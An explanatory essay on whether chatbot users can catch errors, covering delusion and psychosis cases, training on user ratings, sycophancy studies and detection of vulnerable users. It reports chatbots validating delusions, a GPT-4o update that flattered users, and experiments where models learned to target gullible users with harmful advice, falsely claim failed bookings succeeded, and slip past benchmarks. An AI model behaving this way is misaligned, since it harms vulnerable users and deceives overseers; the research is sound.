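Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. He wrote back that he was reporting serious psychological harm. The next reply explained in general terms why users should approach ChatGPT critically, which he had already learned to do, and suggested giving bad answers a thumbs down. He sent more detail, including files of excerpts, but again nobody addressed the harm he had reported.

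Brooks eventually stopped acting on the chatbot's false claims, after three weeks of paranoia, and a study that recorded only that outcome would count him as a success. But the reporting that is supposed to protect other users failed completely in his case. A developer who relies on user reports therefore has to show both that users notice errors and that their reports reach someone who can act on them.

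One case can't show how often this happens, and this one is unlikely to be typical. People who never stop believing a chatbot are less likely to share their transcripts with a researcher, so the cases that outsiders can study in this detail may come mostly from users who eventually recognized the chatbot's errors.

### People with psychosis

Some doctors and journalists use the term "AI-associated psychosis" for cases in which psychotic symptoms begin or worsen while someone is using a chatbot heavily. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of research on patients who use language models, points out that this isn't an established diagnosis. Reports of these cases also can't show that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse, because becoming ill may itself lead a person to withdraw from other people and spend more time with a chatbot.

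*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. After six weeks on an antipsychotic drug, he had improved only a little and was spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. The chatbot may have sustained his beliefs. The treatment may also have been failing for some other reason, and his persistent symptoms may have kept him at the screen.

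*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* reports another single case and compares such exchanges with *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which one person passes a delusion to another. The comparison is only partly helpful, because doctors can assess both people in a *folie à deux*, but no one else can see what the chatbot said unless the patient shows them the conversation.

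Systematic research is scarce. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis, six of them conceptual. In the seventh, Yeung and colleagues simulated users whose messages became increasingly delusional. The chatbots reinforced the delusions to varying degrees, and were especially likely to do so when the user expressed the delusion indirectly. The study gives developers some evidence of how often chatbots make errors with such users, but it can't measure how often real patients would doubt those replies, because its users were simulated.

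### People with dementia and other cognitive impairments

*Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how 45 people aged 60 or over with cognitive impairment used conversational AI. The researchers interviewed 31 of them directly. For the other 14, including everyone with severe impairment, they interviewed a doctor or a relative. The products were mostly health and companionship tools for such users, and many had extra safeguards, so the results may not apply to an ordinary chatbot.

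One woman with mild impairment described being warned not to deal with an issue herself and to contact her family instead. "I didn't fully understand, but I stopped anyway," she said. She had reached the last step of the oversight chain without completing the earlier ones. Stopping may have kept her safe that time, but a person who obeys a warning without understanding it might obey a wrong instruction too. A caregiver said another woman "just does whatever she's told".

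Other participants with mild impairment judged the advice for themselves and resented the restrictions. A 67-year-old man objected that the system told him to consult his family about things he could decide alone. "I am an adult," he said, "and I should have my own dignity." Another man complained that it always told him to see a doctor when he only wanted a general idea. People with impairment can still be aware of it. A man with moderate impairment said he could feel his brain declining, and that limited information, which would once have made him angry, now suited him.

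For people with more severe impairment, someone else often oversaw their use of the system. One caregiver reported that a doctor checked the system's suggestions before the patient followed any of them, and another said the family always discussed them first. A developer could reasonably argue that the caregiver in these households would catch errors, but that argument fails when the patient uses the product alone.

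People with severe impairment seemed to have fewer complaints. Meng and colleagues warn against taking this as a sign that the products suited them. These users may have adjusted their expectations, had caregivers who dealt with the difficulties, or lost the ability to notice or describe a problem. A developer who judged a product by its complaints could therefore conclude that it works best for the people least able to report problems.

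Users who trust a chatbot may never think to check its answers. *The Speculative Future of Conversational AI for Neurocognitive Disorder Screening* (2026) reports interviews about using chatbots to screen for conditions such as dementia, in which one participant said, "Digital things do not lie to anybody." That participant may not have been impaired, and people in the study wanted evidence that the tool was accurate before they relied on it. Still, someone who shares that participant's view and can't remember a warning has little reason to doubt a wrong dose.

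Meng and colleagues' findings may not carry over to people with intellectual disabilities. A person who has had a disability since childhood may have decades of practice recognising when to ask for help, unlike someone whose memory began to fail last year.

None of these studies assessed both people's decision-making capacity and how many of a chatbot's errors they caught. That people with impaired capacity catch a smaller share of errors is therefore a plausible inference from what oversight requires and how conversations go wrong. A developer can't use it to calculate how much smaller that share is, or to assume it is the same for everyone with a particular diagnosis.

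### Benefits for people in distress

Most chatbot conversations with vulnerable users do not involve a shared delusion. Sharma and colleagues found 31,222 conversations with moderate or severe vulnerability, and about 7,200 in the whole sample with a moderate or severe risk of reality distortion. Even if all 7,200 involved vulnerable users, 77% of the vulnerable users' conversations would have been free of that risk, though they could still have contained ordinary mistakes or the other kinds of distortion.

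Some people in distress may also benefit. Garcia and colleagues cite research in which chatbots showed promise for people with autism, panic disorder and compulsive behaviours. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* lists a 2018 study of Wysa, a mental health chatbot. Among users with stress, anxiety or depression, the study found signs of reduced distress but also a potential for dependence. It is weak evidence that today's products help, because it predates the language models they use. But without a chatbot, people often have no help at all. Garcia and colleagues describe a frightened patient alone in a snowstorm with no therapist available, to whom even a limited chatbot could offer some relief.

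The features that attract people in distress to chatbots can also keep others from helping them. In NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), a psychologist explains that chatbots are free, available at any hour and don't judge. Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts over several months but didn't tell her parents, closest friend or therapist how bad things were. She died in February 2025. ChatGPT had recommended a crisis line, but nobody knows whether she contacted it. Her mother believes the chatbot kept Sophie from opening up to other people, though this can't be confirmed. The case shows that a person with a therapist, a close friend and a loving family can still have nobody in a position to check what a chatbot tells them.

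Restricting chatbots for everyone with a psychiatric or neurological diagnosis would treat incapacity as constant. It would have limited the 67-year-old man who wanted to make his own decisions, and it would not have helped Brooks, who had no diagnosis.

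## Why user ratings do not repair the problem

Users also oversee chatbots after the fact by giving answers a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Training on these ratings is meant to make bad answers rarer, but users can mark down only the errors they notice. The parent who trusts the wrong dose may well give that answer a thumbs up. A developer who admits that users miss many errors therefore can't count on ratings to reduce those errors.

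### How a rating changes the model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how ratings enter training. The developer gives the model a prompt, the model writes answers, and the training process scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

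Users rate very few answers, so a developer may train a second model to predict the ratings. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta did this with the heart emoji, which users attached to about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. They used a million examples to train a model to predict how likely an answer was to get a heart. They then trained versions of Meta's Llama model to do well on this prediction and on helpfulness and safety scores derived from expert judgments. They tested these versions on real users.

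The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more hearts than a version trained without them. But its helpfulness score fell by 16%, its safety score also fell, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions, which can help a chatbot find out what a confused user means. Users tend to give hearts to friendly goodbyes, so it also said "bye" about four times as often, sometimes for no reason. Users seldom gave hearts to refusals, so the predictor marked down some appropriate refusals.

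A version with a third of that weight on hearts received 9.7% more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by only 4%. Han and colleagues consider this a healthy balance, and it may be for most users. But the increase in hearts was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where many lonely or distressed users are likely to be, and the published scores don't show which users received the less safe answers.

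### When some users reward a wrong answer

Suppose that a wrong answer is more pleasing than the right one. Compared with the right answer, it gains d rating points from a user who misses the error and loses l points from a user who notices it. If users catch a share c of such errors, the wrong answer gets the higher average rating when:

(1 − c)d > cl, or c < d/(d + l)

If the gain and the loss are equal, training on ratings favours the wrong answer whenever users catch fewer than half of the errors. In the earlier invented example, 99% of users caught 80% of errors and the other 1% caught 10%, for an average of 79.3%. A model that treated everyone alike would therefore learn to give the right answer, but one that could tell the groups apart would get the highest ratings by giving right answers to the 99% and pleasing wrong ones to the 1%.

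The model wouldn't need to be very good at telling the two groups apart. If, for example, 43% of users who mention a recent bereavement belong to the small group, then users who mention one catch just under 50% of errors on average, and ratings favour giving all of them the wrong answer.

Users can also spread false information through ratings on purpose. According to *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), a small number of malicious ratings from ordinary accounts can be enough to spread it to everyone who uses a model.

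### The experiment with 2% of users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on ratings can produce a model that treats a small group of users differently. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had it talk to simulated users. In most settings, a second copy of the model played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.

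The team trained the model on these labels with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each answer rather than comparisons between answers. The retrained model then talked to more simulated users, and the team repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising. The experiment had four settings.

| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
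|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling or violence | Encourage the urge |
| Booking a ticket or table | Hearing nothing about a failed booking | Claim success, carry on as if nothing had failed, or put the user off booking |
| Advice on a risky act | A good experience after choosing the act | Leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with extreme views |

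Harmful answers appeared within a few rounds. One simulated therapy user, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets, was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it. The model called the plan "clever" and explained how to keep anyone from noticing.

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. Williams and colleagues thought this was unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value an uncomfortable truth. They therefore made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. The other users rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background details and encourage their harmful urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

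Average scores are bad at detecting harm to a small share of users. If 2% of users get harmful advice and the rest get good advice, a test on a representative sample will show the rate of harmful advice rising by at most two percentage points. Standard benchmarks may show no rise at all, because their questions don't contain the details that trigger the harmful answers. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original on the sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks the team tried.

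Averaging was only part of the problem, because even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about as well as before. The benchmarks must also have been testing the wrong behaviour. Newer tests measure manipulation directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments in the United States, Britain and India that record both a model's manipulative tactics and the changes in what people believe and do. A developer would still have to report the results by group to find a harm confined to 2% of users.

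The team tried two remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety training into every round, making up as much as 75% of the data. In the therapy setting, this did little to reduce harmful answers but improved benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on the benchmarks would have thought it was working.

Second, they used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model being trained still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

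The experiment has serious limits. No real person rated anything, and a language model playing a gullible patient can only approximate a real patient's responses. The simulated booking tool always failed, and the risky acts turned out well more often than they would in real life. Williams and colleagues aimed to show that this behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2% result with real users, and doing so would be expensive and hard to justify ethically.

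Further tests partly address two other objections. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times as large, although that is still small by current standards. The model also didn't need to be told that a user was gullible. When the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, it learned to target the gameable users even faster. When the two groups had identical descriptions and the model had to tell them apart during the conversation, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. But half of the users in these tests were gameable, so the tests don't show that the model could find gameable users without being told who was gullible if they made up only 2% of users.

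### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update caused the model to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. It also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't publish a test of the ratings on their own.

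Ratings also failed as a check before release. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' approval over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday. User feedback was among the signals that alerted the company, so users helped correct the mistake, but only after the update had reached the public. OpenAI said in its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

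ChatGPT was still encouraging Allan Brooks's false beliefs in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update and gone back to the earlier version.

### Whether people prefer sycophantic chatbots

The GPT-4o episode suggests that users reward flattery, and several experiments have since tested this. The largest set, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), involved 2,405 people in the United States. Some imagined being in a dispute where others had judged them to be wrong, and 800 discussed their own real conflict with a chatbot. People who received sycophantic replies became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the AI more and were more likely to say they would return. Many described the sycophantic AI as "objective"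 or "fair", so they probably hadn't noticed the flattery.

These experiments compared an AI that took the user's side with one that disapproved. Most people dislike disapproval, so a fairer test would include a neutral option. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI and chose which one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic AI 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

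Other results are more reassuring. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people choices about matters such as investing and sharing money, and compared an ordinary chatbot with one told to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic one less useful and less enjoyable. The ordinary chatbot also favoured what people were already inclined to do. Even so, talking to it moved them away from their first inclination on average, and made them slightly more accurate on tasks with a right answer. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed had expected it to strengthen people's initial inclinations.

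The findings are consistent with each other if people like about as much agreement as chatbots already give them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one model that differed only in their written instructions. The accuracy figures come from a benchmark in which a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, while the ratings come from 200 people who discussed topics such as the four-day week.

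| Version | Accuracy under pressure | How people rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 82% | Lowest for respect and satisfaction |
| No special instructions | 60% | Higher |
| Told to be mildly sycophantic | 45% | About the same as with no instructions |
| Told to be very sycophantic | 9% | About the same as with no instructions |

People gave lower ratings to the most accurate version and didn't distinguish between the other three, although those ranged in accuracy from 60% to 9%. They had little chance to notice the difference, because the topics they discussed had no right answers. But many real conversations also have no right answers, and a developer who trained on such ratings would have no reason to prefer the 60% version to the 9% one.

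User approval may therefore discourage developers from making chatbots much more flattering, but it gives them little reason to reduce the flattery. These results are also averages over ordinary volunteers, so they can't rule out a small group that rewards extreme flattery. Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations at risk of distorting their beliefs.

### Training on more than ratings

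Developers can fairly reply that they train models on expert judgments and written principles as well as user ratings. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, discourages sycophancy. OpenAI's account supports this, since another reward signal had kept sycophancy down until the update weakened it. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI also committed to testing for sycophancy before releases and to blocking releases over bad behaviour even when users like the model.

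In Naveed and Fain's experiment, a written instruction to put accuracy first raised the model's accuracy under pressure from 60% to 82%. The model had already been trained, however, so the experiment didn't test a training method. The instruction also lowered approval, so a developer choosing between versions by their ratings would have rejected the more accurate one. Expert judgments don't fully protect a model from the effects of ratings either. In the Meta version that gave the most weight to hearts, expert-based scores still had about three quarters of the total weight, but helpfulness fell.

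Users can also say what is wrong. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) examines corrections that people typed during real conversations. A strong model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when given the correction, and in 70% when it had to improve the answer without it. For a smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%. These figures are approximate because another model judged whether each problem was fixed, and its verdicts on the real conversations agreed only weakly with a human's.

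The study also casts doubt on replacing users with AI judges. When only the strong model's corrected answer had fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred it just 34% of the time. Developers would lose useful information by ignoring what users write. But people who type corrections have already noticed the error, so training on those corrections relies most on the users who need the least protection.

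Another approach is to collect ratings after people know how the advice turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated the outcome instead of waiting for it. Its chatbot advised shoppers who had to buy a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. One version was trained on ratings given right after the conversation, and the other on ratings given after a second model had simulated what happened next, for example that the television lacked the feature. AI raters supplied the ratings for training, and 200 people then tried the finished chatbots.

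| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once the outcome was known (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Straight after the chat, people were about equally satisfied with a chatbot that helped them and one that left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. The delayed ratings removed the reward for raising false hopes, because the chatbot couldn't change the outcome by describing it well. This works even if the simulation is imperfect, because its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot said.

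This is the best measured result for any of the alternatives, but it comes from a small model and a task with a quick, obvious outcome, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. Someone who believes in a conspiracy may never see an outcome that changes their mind. For such users, the simulation would have to include the judgment they lack, such as the knowledge that agreeing with a paranoid man will frighten him more, so its builders would decide what counts as harm.

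### How to read a developer's ratings

Anyone who cites user satisfaction in a safety argument should report ratings and harms separately for each group of users. The invented figures below show what an average can hide. In this example, everyone receives and rates the same number of answers.

| | Approval before update | Approval after | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
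| Most users (98%) | 70% | 72% | 2% | 1% |
| Small group (2%) | 70% | 90% | 2% | 51% |
| **Average** | **70%** | **72.4%** | **2%** | **2%** |

Judged by the averages, the update looks like a small success, since approval has risen and harm hasn't. But half of the answers to the small group are now harmful, and that group's approval has risen the most. A sharp rise in approval among users who are bad at catching errors is a reason to read their conversations before releasing the update. A developer who doesn't know which users are in distress can at least separate the results by topic, as Meta did when it found where the extra hearts came from.

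The reader should also leave out approval from anyone who couldn't have noticed the error. A thumbs up for a birthday poem is good evidence, because the user can read the poem. A thumbs up from the parent for a paracetamol dose shows only that the answer was clear and reassuring. The developer would need to show separately that parents catch most wrong doses before counting such approval as evidence of accuracy.

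These users' ratings are still worth collecting, because the users can judge whether an answer was kind or easy to follow. Their complaints need to be read as well as counted, because a man in a manic episode may give a thumbs down to a chatbot that rightly declined to praise his resignation letter.

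## Recognising users who cannot oversee

To protect users who can't catch errors without changing the product for everyone else, a developer would first have to identify those users. Doctors attempt a similar task in person, and they miss more than half of the people they are looking for.

### What doctors miss face to face

Sessums and Zembrzuska (2011), in *Does This Patient Have Medical Decision-Making Capacity?*, reviewed 43 studies of adult patients without severe mental illness. About 2.8% of healthy older people lacked the capacity to make a medical decision, compared with 26% of patients on medical wards. Clinicians recognised only 42% of the patients who lacked capacity, but the review's figures imply that they wrongly doubted only about 5% of those who had it. At these rates, among 1,000 patients on medical wards, clinicians would identify 109 of the 260 who lack capacity, miss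 the other 151, and wrongly doubt 39 of those who have it.

According to Barstow and colleagues, it isn't clear whether doctors fail to notice incapacity or are reluctant to diagnose it. Reluctance would be understandable, because the diagnosis can take away a patient's right to decide. A chatbot has even less information than a doctor, since no relative is there to tell it that the user isn't normally like this.

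Hospitals also miss patients who lack capacity because staff don't assess them. In *Managing Dual Diagnosis Patients and the Importance of Assessing Capacity*, Hyndman, Ricciardi and colleagues (2025) reviewed the records of 696 admissions to two psychiatric wards in London and found capacity assessments in 243 (34.9%). Only five of those assessments covered whether the patient understood the harm that drugs or alcohol could do. Staff may have made other assessments without recording them.

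Most psychiatric patients can make decisions about their treatment. One of the reviews summarised in *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* found that a median of 29% of psychiatric inpatients lacked capacity. Another put the figure at 45% in psychiatric settings and 34% in medical ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. A third found that 48% of people with schizophrenia had capacity, with results ranging from 26% to 67%. Barstow and colleagues give higher rates of incapacity for Alzheimer's disease (54%) and learning disabilities (68%), though many people with these conditions still have capacity. Most of the psychiatric evidence comes from hospitals, and people well enough to use a chatbot at home are probably more likely to have capacity.

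### What a positive test result means

A likelihood ratio is the number by which a test result multiplies the odds that a person has the condition:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

For a positive result, the ratio is the share of affected people who test positive divided by the share of unaffected people who do.

Sessums and Zembrzuska recommend the Aid to Capacity Evaluation, a structured interview about a specific medical decision. A positive result, which points to incapacity, has a likelihood ratio of 8.5. On a medical ward, where 26% of patients lack capacity, the odds of incapacity before the test are 0.26 to 0.74, or 0.35. Multiplying by 8.5 gives odds of 2.99, a probability of about 75%. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.21 and lowers the probability to about 7%, so either result is useful on the ward.

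Suppose the same interview were given to a group in which only 0.07% of people were affected. That is the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). This is only an illustration, since the interview wasn't designed for chatbot users and psychosis isn't the same as incapacity. The odds that someone was affected would be about 0.0007 before the interview. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 8.5 gives odds of 0.006 after a positive result, or a probability of about 0.6%, so roughly 168 of every 169 positive results would be false alarms. For a positive result to be right half the time, the likelihood ratio would have to be near 1,400.

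Another instrument in the review, the Hopkins Competency Assessment Test, has an estimated ratio of 54, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3.5 to 846. Even a ratio of 846 would leave the probability at 37%.

General tests of thinking also reveal little about people with middling scores. On the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point test of memory and other mental skills, a score below 20 multiplies the odds of incapacity by 6.3 and a score above 24 multiplies them by 0.14. A score from 20 to 24 multiplies them by 0.87, which barely changes them. Software that judged users by how confused their typing looked would probably also help least with the people a developer was unsure about.

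### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI published three sets of estimates in October 2025.

| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

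Some people belong in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them more than once. OpenAI says its detection system has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of these conversations. It compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. False positives also affect the estimates. A detector that wrongly flagged seven healthy users in every 10,000 would give an uncorrected figure of 0.07% even if nobody was ill.

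OpenAI warned that these numbers could change substantially and that later measurements might not be comparable. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) still describes such cases as rare but gives no new percentages.

The estimates count signs of illness or distress, and don't measure whether anyone can make a decision or catch an error. Some of the people in the first row would notice a wrong dose at once. Many people who wouldn't notice it are missing from all three rows, including the drunk pharmacist, the person with dementia and the exhausted parent. The share of users who can't oversee ChatGPT at a given moment is therefore unknown, but probably much higher than 0.07%.

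When more users are unable to catch errors, a larger share of the flags are correct, but there is also less reason to single people out. Kim and colleagues tested ordinary adults on hard trivia questions, and the adults missed most of the chatbot's errors. For questions like those, a perfect detector would flag most users, so it would be simpler to protect everybody.

Rates per user, per message and per conversation can't be compared directly either. Suppose 1,000 people each have 20 conversations a week, and two of them mention suicide in one conversation each. That is 0.2% of users but 0.01% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues' rate for severe vulnerability, roughly one in 300, is per Claude conversation, so it doesn't show that Claude's users are worse off than ChatGPT's.

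The share of users in crisis also depends on the period measured. If 0.15% of users are in crisis each week, the share over a year could range from 0.15%, if they are always the same people, to 7.8%, if they are different people every week. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, so a list of vulnerable users would soon be out of date.

### Software that reads conversations

Developers look for these users mainly with classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested one built by Verily, the health technology company where most of them work. They used 1,800 simulated messages, half of which described a crisis such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or abuse. The filter caught 99.0% of the crises and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the other messages. On 794 messages from an outside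 dataset, it caught 98.2% of the crises but wrongly flagged 14.1% of the rest. A filter's error rate on one set of messages may therefore be a poor guide to its error rate on another.

A general moderation model from OpenAI raised only one false alarm on Verily's 900 ordinary messages, but it missed 58% of the crises. Its detection rate was therefore roughly 400 times its false-alarm rate. Most of the missed crises should have been easy to catch, because about 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger outright.

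Real users are often less direct. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, which employs most of the researchers. They used a language model to flag suicidal thoughts or self-harm and had clinicians separately review 600 randomly chosen conversations. The clinicians found such content in six. The model had flagged all six and five others, so only 54.5% of its flags were right, but it had correctly passed 99.2% of the conversations without such content. Because the clinicians found only six cases, the share of such conversations the model catches could be as low as 54%.

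Ash also has a separate safety classifier, and clinicians confirmed that it had missed 80 conversations about suicide or self-harm. Ash still gave the user crisis resources in 77 of them. One user invented a code in which shapes stood for things like self-harm scars and colours for the level of danger, with red meaning "about to do it". The classifier missed the user's later messages written only in this code.

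The table shows the probability that a flag from each test would be correct at different base rates. The tests look for different things, and some judge messages or conversations instead of people, so the table compares only the arithmetic.

| Test (likelihood ratio) | Base rate 26% | 1% | 0.15% | 0.07% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid to Capacity Evaluation (8.5) | 75% | 8% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Verily's filter, outside messages (7) | 71% | 7% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
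| Language model judging Ash conversations (119) | 98% | 55% | 15% | 8% |
| Verily's filter, simulated messages (124) | 98% | 56% | 16% | 8% |

A chatbot company would also be testing each person repeatedly. If the Ash judge's mistakes were independent, someone who had 20 harmless conversations in a week would have about a 16% chance of at least one false flag. The mistakes probably aren't independent, and a novelist writing about a suicide might get dozens of false flags. Anthropic uses a classifier on Claude.ai that flags fictional scenarios about suicide and self-harm along with real ones. A flag there only brings up a banner with helpline details, which is a minor interruption for the novelist.

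Some signs appear only over time, and OpenAI now looks for these too. A specially trained model writes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier worrying conversations, which ChatGPT can use for a limited period if a serious concern comes up. In OpenAI's tests of difficult cases, the new measures improved ChatGPT's rate of safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the risk was spread over several conversations. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes, which could affect a person's later conversations. OpenAI gave no false-positive rate, so outsiders can't estimate how many ordinary users have such a note. The system covers only harm to oneself or others, so it isn't meant to pick up mania or a failing memory.

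### Guessing a user's age

Age should be easier to detect than incapacity because far more users are teenagers than have psychosis, and a passport can show whether a guess about age was right. Capacity can't be checked this way because, as MacIntyre, Cockerill and colleagues (2023) point out in *Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence*, it has no gold standard.

OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists some of the signals the company uses to predict a user's age, including the general topics they talk about, the times of day they use ChatGPT and the age of their account. The prediction can override the date of birth the user gave. If it suggests that someone is under 18, OpenAI moves their account to a version for teenagers with extra protections and fewer features. An adult moved by mistake can regain the adult version by giving a live selfie or an identity document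 to another company, Persona, which deletes it within seven days. OpenAI receives the person's date of birth or an age estimate, but not the picture.

OpenAI says the system isn't perfect. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in March 2026 that it classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. Calculating a likelihood ratio would also require the share of adults it classes as minors. If that share were 5% and 50 of every 1,000 accounts belonged to minors, the system would restrict 44 minors and about 48 adults, so more than half of the restricted accounts would belong to adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults in this position who felt that proving their age invaded their privacy. OpenAI says the restrictions cover depictions of self-harm, which could be a real loss to an adult writing about their own past.

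The system can also miss teenagers who state their age. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) reports tests by the advocacy group Common Sense Media. Using adult accounts, testers sent about 1,000 prompts over a week on subjects such as puberty and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved them to the teenage version, even after they had repeatedly written that they were 13 and its replies had mentioned 13-year-olds. The testers were posing as teenagers, so other signals may have pointed to an adult, and a week may be too short for the system to reclassify an account. Even so, a user's repeated statement that they are 13 is better evidence of their age than the time of day they use ChatGPT.

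Alerts to parents had a similar weakness. On new accounts linked to a parent, the testers talked about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for up to an hour without triggering an alert. Four alerts arrived during the wider tests, all from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI later disclosed that its systems can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account, though Fowler says that some failures happened well after that. If the alerts depend on a long history, they are most likely to miss a teenager's first crisis.

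### Human reviewers, and the people they read about

A human reviewer can make a flag much more reliable, because a second test multiplies the odds produced by the first. For a user from a group with a base rate of 0.15%, a flag from a classifier with a likelihood ratio of 119 raises the probability to 15%. If a reviewer whose judgement is independent and has a likelihood ratio of 8.5 agrees with the flag, the probability rises to 60%.

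OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adult users nominate a friend or relative in advance. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the situation before ChatGPT notifies that contact. OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour, and concedes that a notification may not always reflect what the user is going through. The feature doesn't help users who never signed up, and many people don't expect to need it.

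The difficulty is finding enough reviewers. The Ash judge's error rate would produce about 8,400 false alarms per million conversations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read.

Review also has drawbacks for users. A stranger may read something that the user hasn't told their family, and a user who learns this may stop confiding in the chatbot and still not confide in anyone else. Being told that software has flagged you as possibly ill is also unpleasant, especially for people who have spent years persuading doctors that a diagnosis doesn't make them incompetent.

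Mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. On the London wards, staff recorded a capacity assessment in 51% of Black patients' admissions and 20% of White patients'. Some of this gap may reflect who was on which ward, since 88.5% of the assessments took place on a men's intensive care ward. But MacIntyre and colleagues cite research showing that doctors are more likely to request formal capacity evaluations for minority patients. They warn that an AI trained on biased assessments could repeat or magnify the bias. They still think AI could help screen patients for a closer look or expose doctors' biases, but that it can't yet replace doctors in deciding who has capacity.

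MacIntyre and colleagues also object to lists of risk factors that include low education or a language barrier, as Barstow and colleagues' list does. A classifier built from such a list might treat clumsy English as a sign of an impaired mind. Second-language speakers may well catch fewer errors, but they need an answer in a language they read easily.

### Warning signs and high stakes

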